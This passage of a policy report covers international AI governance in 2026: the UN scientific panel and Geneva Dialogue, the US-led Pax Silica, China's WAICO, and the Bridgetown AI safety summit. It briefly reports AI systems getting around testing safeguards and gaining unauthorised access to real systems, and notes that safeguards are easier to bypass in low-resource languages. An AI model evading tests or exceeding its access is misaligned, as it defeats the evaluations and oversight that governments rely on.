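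Two of their other complaints are weaker. They think the panel gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk because of the interests of its best-known members. But most of the report's seven chapters cover other subjects, and many of its examples are harms that people already suffer. The critics also object to the panel's reliance on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel acknowledges that companies control much of the evidence, and some of its measures of progress come from outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The report could still state more clearly which figures come from the companies.

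Governments will have another chance to change the panel's rules during a review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether and how the panel continues, even though the members' terms last until February 2029.

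## The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026: every state invited

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to every member state, unlike the summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi. Delegations from 163 countries came, almost six times as many as at Bletchley. Before the meeting, Morocco's UN ambassador, Hilale, warned other governments that if they failed, the rules for AI would "continue to be written within exclusive clubs", iAfrica reported.

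### A mandate to talk

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the scientific panel in the same resolution. The Dialogue is meant for governments and others to compare experience and discuss cooperation, but it cannot adopt rules. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, each session may last up to two days and takes place alongside another UN conference in Geneva or New York. A small delegation can therefore cover two events on one trip.

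The resolution lists seven topics, which the organisers grouped into four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in capacity and access, safe AI and compatible rules, and human rights and human oversight. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called in his opening speech for a ban on "killer robots", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first plenary.

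### Two small states in the chair

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both small states, wrote the official account of the Geneva meeting. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, appointed them co-chairs in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025). El Salvador had not attended the Bletchley summit, and Estonia had taken part only through the EU.

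The two co-chairs also led six months of consultations. López described both countries' UN missions as "quite small", and Tammsaar thanked three colleagues for 249 days of work. A secretariat coordinated by ITU and UNESCO helped them, and few states of this size could run such a meeting without that support.

The organisers also invited applications to chair the four thematic discussions. One member state and one representative from outside government would lead each discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The United Nations asked governments to nominate a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative by 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting. Any state could apply, but the required rank and short notice favoured governments that could easily spare a senior official.

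### How governments shared the floor

The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside three and a half hours over the two days for government statements. If all 163 delegations had spoken separately, each would have had about 77 seconds. The G77 and other blocs saved time by making joint statements.

The speakers' list still ran over into the second day, when the session resumed with Germany's digital minister. The last plenary mixed government and other speakers. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Chile's science minister was followed by the chief executive of Current AI, a Russian deputy minister and then a researcher from a Senegalese university. That session also ran late, and López said she hoped there would be more time to hear every speaker.

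The major powers used the meeting in different ways. The United States, which had voted against the scientific panel in February, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Russia's deputy minister promoted two Russian language models and offered to work with other countries. Governments did not have to approve an outcome, so none of these powers could block one, and they had little need to settle their differences.

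### Who came

In their summary, the co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the closing ceremony, however, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a report on a follow-up meeting, gives much lower figures of some 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. People who registered but did not attend probably explain part of the gap. The summary's figures are the best available because the co-chairs published them two months later, when they had had time to check them.

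Even by the highest count, at least 30 member states sent no delegation, although Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together.

### The figure of 111 newcomers

Guterres has also said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined any discussion on AI. There appears to be no published list of the 111 or definition of what counted as a discussion. Tammsaar gave reporters a similar figure on the opening day, recalling that Guterres had told the co-chairs that more than 100 countries had recently had no involvement in AI affairs. He then spoke of "107 of the 170 countries represented here", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript in which the sentence may be garbled.

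Taken literally, the claim about 111 countries is false. Ninety UN members endorsed the New Delhi declaration and 103 did not. Even if all 103 had come to Geneva, there would have been fewer than 111 newcomers. The few governments that endorsed the declaration late do not make up the difference. The claim also leaves out the UN's earlier work on AI.

The figure probably comes from the older count of 118 states that had joined none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN by 2024. Guterres may have meant that 111 of those 118 states came to Geneva. That is possible but would be odd, because it would mean that only seven of the 118 stayed away, while about 23 of the 75 states that had joined at least one initiative did. Those 75 include nearly all of Europe.

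The attendance figures do show a large change in access. Only 75 member states were party to any of the seven initiatives in 2024, so at least 88 of the 163 countries in Geneva were outside all of them. More than half the delegations therefore came from countries that had been missing from the main texts written outside the UN.

### Capacity first or safety first

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

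The questionnaire, as reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026), asked which themes reflected a respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement" and allowed up to four choices. A government could therefore choose both safety and capacity-building. The order of the themes shows how often respondents chose each one, not how serious they thought the risks were, so it does not show that governments care less about danger than companies and researchers do. Most UN members are also developing countries, which have the most to gain from help with skills and computing power.

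The two priorities also overlap, because testing an AI model takes trained staff and computing power. The day after the Dialogue, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI presented plans for its own AI safety report, according to Global Network Initiative. The report will examine how weak institutions and dependence on foreign suppliers make AI more dangerous in poorer countries. Participants heard that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. The network plans to publish the first full edition in time for the Swiss summit in June 2027.

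### What the co-chairs wrote

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The table compares the themes of the Geneva discussions with the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them.

| Theme of discussion | Place in the four areas of convergence |
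|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects | First area, which says that opportunities must be weighed against risks |
| Capacity and access | Second area, and part of the first |
| Safe AI and compatible rules | Compatible rules are in the fourth area; safety has no area of its own |
| Human rights and oversight | Third area, with emphasis on protecting children |

Capacity-building, the governments' first priority, therefore got much more prominence than safety. The summary calls for sustained investment in it and lists gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The four areas cover safety mainly through a general reference to risks and the protection of children. The co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety. But a government looking for a shared risk assessment would learn little from these four areas about which AI systems are dangerous or how to test them. It would have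 to turn to the scientific panel's preliminary report, which the panel's co-chairs presented at the Dialogue.

The third area, human rights, shows how much freedom the co-chairs had. They reported convergence on it, although EJIL: Talk! found that neither the G77's statement nor that of a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building had mentioned the subject. The omission does not mean they opposed it, but in a negotiated text those governments could have asked for different wording. Tammsaar, one of the two people writing the summary, had told reporters that human rights were "a foundation for all of it".

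### Tracing a smaller country's proposal

The summary's point that countries need capacity, "not access alone", is the one most likely to have come from a smaller country. López made a similar point at the opening, telling delegates that effective participation takes skills, infrastructure, financing and institutions as well as a place at the meeting. As the summary's co-author, she could add the idea herself. But the scientific panel had made the same point in its report a few days earlier, and the G77 had been asking for help with capacity since 2025, so López may have been recording a common view.

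The emphasis on children is even harder to trace. Romania asked for it in the last plenary, but Guterres had opened the meeting by proposing a child safety pledge for AI companies. G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online in June, and Tammsaar was president of UNICEF's executive board.

No proposal from a smaller state that wasn't chairing can be clearly traced to the four areas. The UN has put the written submissions online, so researchers can look for matching language, but a match would not show who persuaded the co-chairs. In her closing speech, López said she had been struck by a remark from the representative of a small country, "We are here not to be a footnote." She did not name the country.

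The evidence for small-state influence is strongest for El Salvador and Estonia, which were in charge of drafting the text. Their influence came from being appointed to that role, so it doesn't show that other small delegations could change the text by attending.

### What an open invitation leaves unequal

The four thematic discussions ran two at a time. On the second morning, a lone delegate had to choose between the sessions on safe AI and human rights, both three hours long. The UN streamed the sessions, so the delegate could watch the other one later but could not speak in it. The Dialogue also had 24 side events. Larger delegations could divide the work, much as they do at the climate panel.

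Travel was another obstacle. The United Nations had a page on participation support for Geneva, where governments and others could look for help. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups asked the secretariat to help people from the Global South get visas for the next session. They also asked for earlier confirmation of speaking slots and more direct exchange with governments. These requests mostly concern people outside government, but a small ministry would also struggle to prepare if it learned late whether its minister would speak.

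Tanner and colleagues summarise an expert meeting held two weeks after the Dialogue, where more than one participant thought Geneva had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and high-level. The Center on International Cooperation argues that universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement harder. That seems right, though Geneva did not fully test it, because governments did not try to negotiate a common text.

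The summary is not binding. When a journalist asked about concrete results, López pointed to the summary and to a voluntary online hub where governments and organisations list their projects. Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly proposals for a global fund to pay for AI skills, data and computing power. More than 20 states had already nominated centres for a UN-supported training and exchange network. The fund and the network could help countries that put capacity-building first, but they depend on voluntary action or later decisions.

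### One more session

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis endorsed none of the declarations from the four host-led summits. Williams will have a harder job than López had, because the 2027 co-chairs must also seek "common understandings" among governments. Both small and large delegations will then have more influence over the text.

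The Dialogue has no mandate for a third session after New York, as participants in the expert meeting pointed out. The General Assembly would have to extend it, although the UN's website describes it as a yearly event. More than 500 of the written submissions included requests for the process to continue. The scientific panel's members serve until February 2029, so without an extension the panel could publish a report in 2028 with no Dialogue where governments could discuss it.

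## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization: groupings led by the two largest AI powers

On 25 June 2026, eleven days before the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva, the United States began the second summit of Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Both groupings matter for a shared assessment of AI risks, although neither exists to produce one, because governments join them to get chips, models, training and investment from the United States and China, whose AI systems the assessment would have to examine.

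### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration about minerals, energy, chips and other things that AI depends on. Seven countries signed at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven more joined over the next six months. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. No African country had signed by August, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (2026).

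The United States has not published criteria for joining. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said the coalition would grow "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). He also called the coalition a "two-way street" whose members could help shape its priorities. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* records the criticism that the coalition's membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

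A wider group of 35 governments, including the United States, signed a second text in June, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They will also explore exporting "our AI stack", meaning AI hardware and software as a package, to partner countries. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. A government could sign it without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

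In November a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The seven founders signed, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the June entrants did. The declaration is mainly meant to stop others from obtaining or misusing AI technology, according to Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The working group on technology security could in theory also study dangerous AI systems.

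### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is a treaty organisation headquartered in Shanghai that covers only civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed its founding agreement article by article. Its members promise to widen access to AI, cooperate on developing it, and "collectively address AI risks". They will also match buyers with suppliers, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source AI.

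Any state can apply to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its Council, where every member has a seat, approves applications. The Council decides by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend. If exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 could outvote the other eight, even if those eight included China.

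This formally gives a small state more power than it had at any of the host-led summits, but China will have many other ways to influence the organisation, which Magliveras describes as "devised and so far executed by one state". The agreement also takes effect after only three ratifications, so a few governments could make the early decisions.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Togo, Tanzania, Sudan and the Caribbean island state of Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that by 9 November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify.

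Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and so were three of the eight that followed. Speakers at the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised said WAICO had "few African participants", which does not match these figures. The speakers were right that no Western country had signed.

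| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Size | 23 countries and the EU in June 2026 | 29 countries in July 2026, 38 by November |
| How to join | Sign the declaration; no published criteria | Apply; the Council approves |
| Decisions | No public framework | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails |
| Money | Fund of $250 million announced | Members' contributions, gifts and project income |
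| Body to assess AI risks | None | None, but the Council can create new bodies |

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

A few days before G7 leaders met in Évian, France, on 15 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cut off every foreign user, including friendly governments. The G7 then discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). At the summit, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules for AI, and Canada agreed. The US government let the two models return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

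China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries on the last day of the summit to join the organisation that became WAICO. A senior Chinese economic official criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology. China had a good argument, because anyone can download its leading open models, while the US government had just shown that it could withdraw American models overnight.

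France included Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in the summit's discussions, so The Next Web's claim that the G7 had not consulted the Global South about trusted partners is a little too strong. But the seven members decided whom to include, and there was no published standard for which countries counted as trusted.

### El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Kenya

Kazakhstan joined both groupings within three weeks, apparently without either power making it choose between them. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the Pax Silica documents in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

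| | El Salvador | Kazakhstan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Joined in June 2026 | Joined in June 2026 | Not a signatory |
| WAICO | Not among the founders named publicly | Signed in July 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |
| UN work on AI | Co-chaired the 2026 Dialogue | Belongs to an ITU commission of leaders and executives | Represented the G77 in the 2025 talks |
| National on the UN scientific panel | No | No | No |

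Although the United States opposed the UN panel, El Salvador's ambassador opened the UN Dialogue as co-chair less than two weeks after the country joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping.

Kenya signed with China but kept its links to the other side. It took part in the G7 discussions and belongs to the network of government institutes that test AI. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that in September it also signed a declaration with Anthropic to cooperate on responsible AI and research. Kenya could therefore deal directly with an American developer without belonging to Pax Silica.

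Kazakhstan may be unusual in joining both groups. Official statements and press reports, including those of TV BRICS and the Lesotho Tribune, name 28 of WAICO's 38 founders, and only Kazakhstan was also among Pax Silica's 24 signatories in June. Its critical minerals, energy and location between Europe and Asia make it worth courting, while Lesotho has much less to bargain with.

Most of Southeast Asia has also stayed out of the American grouping. Only Singapore and the Philippines had signed by June, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026), while Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei are founding members of WAICO.

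Smaller countries can therefore belong to several groupings for now. This could change if the ten San Francisco signatories turn their promises about technology transfer into conditions for the rest of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan would then have to show that American chips or designs were not reaching its Chinese partners. The EU, which also joined in June, would meet such conditions more easily.

### What members get

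Pax Silica's clearest offer to a smaller country is in Panama, where the State Department announced up to $50 million for a system that uses AI to check cargo, so that trusted shipments of chips and minerals can clear customs faster. The Philippines has a 4,000-acre industrial zone linked to the initiative. Kazakhstan hopes for investment in data centres and mineral processing, and Madiyev said the country wanted to "move beyond the role of a raw materials supplier".

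In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much the government had provided. As of 17 November, it had also not confirmed that anyone had received the award for the Panama project.

China's offer is easier to quantify. In July Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for the Global South over five years and help for 30 countries with a weather-warning system, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*. That is 1,000 places a year, or about seven for each member of the G77. Seven more trained people would make a noticeable difference to a ministry with three AI specialists, but the programme would not give a country its own testing institute.

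Neither grouping guarantees dependable access to good models, which many governments want most. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories were seeking reassurance about American models after the Anthropic order. WAICO membership adds little to a country's access, since non-members can download the same Chinese models. Some speakers at the experts' meeting called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

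These benefits also have little to do with knowledge of AI risks. A country that trained its own testers through WAICO could later contribute more to a shared assessment, but it would be in an awkward position if those testers found a serious fault in a Chinese model. A Pax Silica member waiting for American investment would have a similar problem if it found one in an American model.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

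The United States and China also said in May 2026 that they would work together on AI guardrails, The Next Web reported, but few details had emerged by mid-June. In late July, the experts at Tanner and colleagues' meeting still thought distrust was limiting cooperation and that the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents. They saw more promise in narrow subjects, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download, or reporting risks to the financial system.

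Earlier talks of this kind led Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to affirm in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other countries had good reason to welcome this, but they had no part in wording it.

A wider agreement could work in the same way. Because the two countries dominate AI computing, a list of dangers that both accepted would probably influence developers more than a UN text. The two governments would have good reasons to include biological weapons, attacks on banks and loss of control over AI, because these threaten both countries.

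If the US and Chinese governments settled an account of AI risks between themselves, they would have less reason to include dangers that mainly affect other countries, such as losing access to foreign computing power and models that fail in smaller languages. The UN panel covered both. Other countries could endorse the account or write their own, but they would struggle to add these subjects to it afterwards.

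### Five interests that obstruct a common assessment

Commercial advantage is the most openly stated of these interests. The 35 signatories in June say they want to export AI together, and according to The Sentinel, Helberg's administration sees AI as an economic opportunity rather than something to constrain. China promotes its products too. At the Shanghai conference, its planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. A government trying to sell AI abroad has little reason to publicise how its companies' models fail.

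Control over access is a separate problem, because people who cannot use a model cannot test it. The order against Anthropic interrupted foreign use of two leading models. The G7's idea of trusted partners would help the countries it covers, but it could also mean that only some governments can examine the most capable models, while others depend on their reports.

Secrecy prevents others from seeing the evidence. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government decides through a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release. In November the administration was refusing to release information about this framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable,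 because a detailed account of how a model assists with a cyberattack could help an attacker.

Distrust of UN bodies is an obstacle mainly on the American side. The United States voted against the UN panel's members, and its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. China takes the opposite position in public. The WAICO agreement calls for convergence with the UN process, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Magliveras mentions the suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. WAICO's 38 founders make up a fifth of the UN's members, so a common position among them would carry some weight there and could make Washington more suspicious.

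The demand to put development first comes largely from poorer countries themselves. China has built its offer around that demand, and its foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Development is a legitimate priority, but it becomes an obstacle when a host uses it to justify leaving dangers out of a text, or when a small ministry has to spend all its time negotiating access.

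Secrecy and control over access are probably the most serious of the five, because a scientific panel has no good substitute for evidence that a government or company withholds. A panel can still publish its findings without American support, as the UN's did in July, and it can cover development and danger in one report.

### Where interests converged

Both groupings' founding texts support trustworthy AI, but the phrases they use don't commit anyone to a particular view of the risks. *The Pax Silica Declaration* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) calls trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", and WAICO's members promise to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

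The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report provide better evidence. Both had Chinese contributors, and they share many concerns. According to Tanner and colleagues, both also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

Both governments have also moved towards testing AI, though separately. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. On 8 July, at an ITU workshop in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Shared tests would be a modest start and would let the two countries compare results without first agreeing on who should govern AI.

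## Bridgetown, November 2026: a small state co-hosts a summit on AI safety

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for AI models to be tested under common standards. Neither country has a leading AI developer. The appeal came the day before national leaders began their yearly speeches at the UN General Assembly in New York.

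There was already a public dispute about AI risk that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned about it after President Donald Trump played it down, and some AI companies were calling for slower development, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Trump also brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

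### The Norwegian and Finnish call

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories refer to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
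- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

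The requests become weaker as they become more ambitious. The signatories ask companies to make testing mandatory in their own protocols, but they do not ask governments to require it by law. They ask governments only to explore an international institution, which would be the biggest change. They also return to thresholds, a subject that ministers took up in Seoul in 2024 and that France left out of the Paris declaration. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds and measure when a model crosses one, which requires access to the models.

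The Norwegian government counted 22 supporters at the launch. These covered 20 states and the European Commission, whose president signed, with Finland counted twice because its president and prime minister both signed. Global Issues reported that the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

Eleven of the first 20 states to sign the call belong to the UN's Western group. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and there were none from Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States and China were not among the first 20, although an institution that verified anything about frontier AI would depend on both. The 20 did include Kenya and Kazakhstan, which had signed the agreement to found the China-led WAICO, and Australia and Singapore, which were founding members of the US-led Pax Silica.

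### "A new form of gatekeeping"

Many governments in New York that week were more worried about being shut out of AI than about its dangers. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control who gets the technology. A pause in training new models would have little direct effect on Pakistan, which has no frontier developer. The danger is in the rules that might come with a pause, such as a list of approved buyers. The American order against Anthropic in June had shown that this danger was not just theoretical. Støre and Stubb had partly anticipated the objection in their text, which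 asks for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access.

The prime ministers of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Congo and South Africa linked AI to the minerals they export, which gives them something to bargain with. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies.

Some speakers went further and questioned the emphasis on risk. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." At the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, his government had endorsed the warnings about severe harm. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised that he would not regulate AI in advance and would limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

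Others wanted more rules, including controls on frontier AI, and a part in writing them. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, which would go well beyond the Norwegian and Finnish call that his foreign minister had signed. South Africa, another signatory, asked for an African stake in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

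### How the summit came together

Two months later, Mottley and Guterres co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, a one-day meeting held in person and online on 23 November. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026), a local press report, is dated 31 October, 23 days before the summit. A small foreign ministry would have struggled to prepare a detailed position in that time. The UN scientific panel on AI was also due to meet in Barbados that month, which probably made it easier for its members to take part in the summit.

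The organisers expected about 150 participants, roughly as many as came to Bletchley Park. Global Issues listed Norwegian and Finnish ministers among the expected guests, along with company executives, directors of AI safety institutes and scientists from the UN panel. Although the UN co-hosted the summit, a meeting of that size could not have seated all 193 member states. Xinhua later reported in Chinese that more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, which may include people who joined online. Neither figure is a count of governments, so neither can be compared with the 28 countries at Bletchley or the 163 in Geneva.

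The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China. This would let both powers follow the discussion, but their representatives would be less senior than at Bletchley, where China had sent a vice-minister.

The organisers excluded military uses of AI from the summit, as the General Assembly had done for the UN Dialogue. Guterres still told the summit that a machine choosing whom to kill was "absolutely unacceptable", and the next day he told the Security Council that AI was increasing autonomy across military functions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

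The hosts also decided not to negotiate an outcome, and with three weeks' public notice they could hardly have done so. This kept anyone from blocking or diluting a text, but it also meant that nobody had to accept one.

### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reported that the document urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres told reporters that "a call from Bridgetown" also asked UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks.

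Mottley gave a longer list of what participants wanted, including stronger institutions for responding to AI risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. It is not clear from these accounts whether the Call includes her whole list or some of it only came up in discussion.

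Regional pools of computing power make sense for small countries. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and would probably leave a large computing cluster idle much of the time, while a dozen Caribbean states could keep one busy. A shared cluster would also help governments test AI models, but mainly those that anyone can download. The leading American models run on their developers' own servers, so a government needs the company's permission to examine them even if it owns GPUs. The states would also have to agree on who pays for the cluster and who gets to use it first.

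Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of $3 billion. Split equally among the G77's 134 members, that would be a one-time payment of about $22 million each. He told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but Verum Signal's automated fact-check, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), found that he had proposed it to the Assembly. The error matters because it suggests that governments already back the fund.

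A UN-supported training and exchange network is further along, with 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies also have their own reasons to support capacity-building. Microsoft, for example, would like more customers in the Global South. Its president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that it also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

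### A framework without legal force

Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral AI risk management framework within a year. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise carry these out. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

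Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and common terms. A shared risk assessment depends on both. If Kenya and Barbados ran the same test for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, each could use the other's results. At present, two governments may both call a model "safe" after testing for different things. Guterres also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses.

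Oversight is the weak point. Guterres wants it to be independent and credible, but overseers need access to the models, and a voluntary framework cannot force companies to provide it. At the closing press conference, a reporter asked whether small states needed enforceable rules, given that the framework did not yet exist and would not be binding.

A binding text would probably lose the United States, which rejects global governance of AI and is where most leading developers are based. A treaty would also take far longer than a year. Binding talks can also fail, as the COP31 climate conference in Antalya did the day before the summit. Guterres blamed pressure from the fossil fuel industry for that collapse. But small islands won their 1.5 °C report in treaty talks that needed every government's consent. A voluntary framework would give them no such leverage, since large countries could go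 ahead without them.

### Mottley's kill switch

At the summit, a questioner put two ideas to Mottley. One was that an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank's systems. The other was a "kill switch" that would let her government block the company's models in an emergency. She agreed with both and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

A kill switch would help with models that Barbados buys. A contract could oblige the seller to stop the service on request, or let the government disconnect it. Neither would stop an agent that somebody runs from another country, or a model that people have already downloaded. A government that used a purchased model in its hospitals would also need a replacement ready before switching it off.

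Liability works better in the bank example, because it applies even to a company that never sold anything in Barbados. But the bank would have to trace the attack to a particular model and then find a court whose judgment the company would obey.

Mottley wants the customer, as well as the supplier, to be able to end the service. Nearly the reverse happened in June, when the US government cut off foreign users of American models without asking their governments. In July, the UN panel warned about suppliers withdrawing computing power. Mottley's demand would not protect Barbados from losing a model it wanted to keep.

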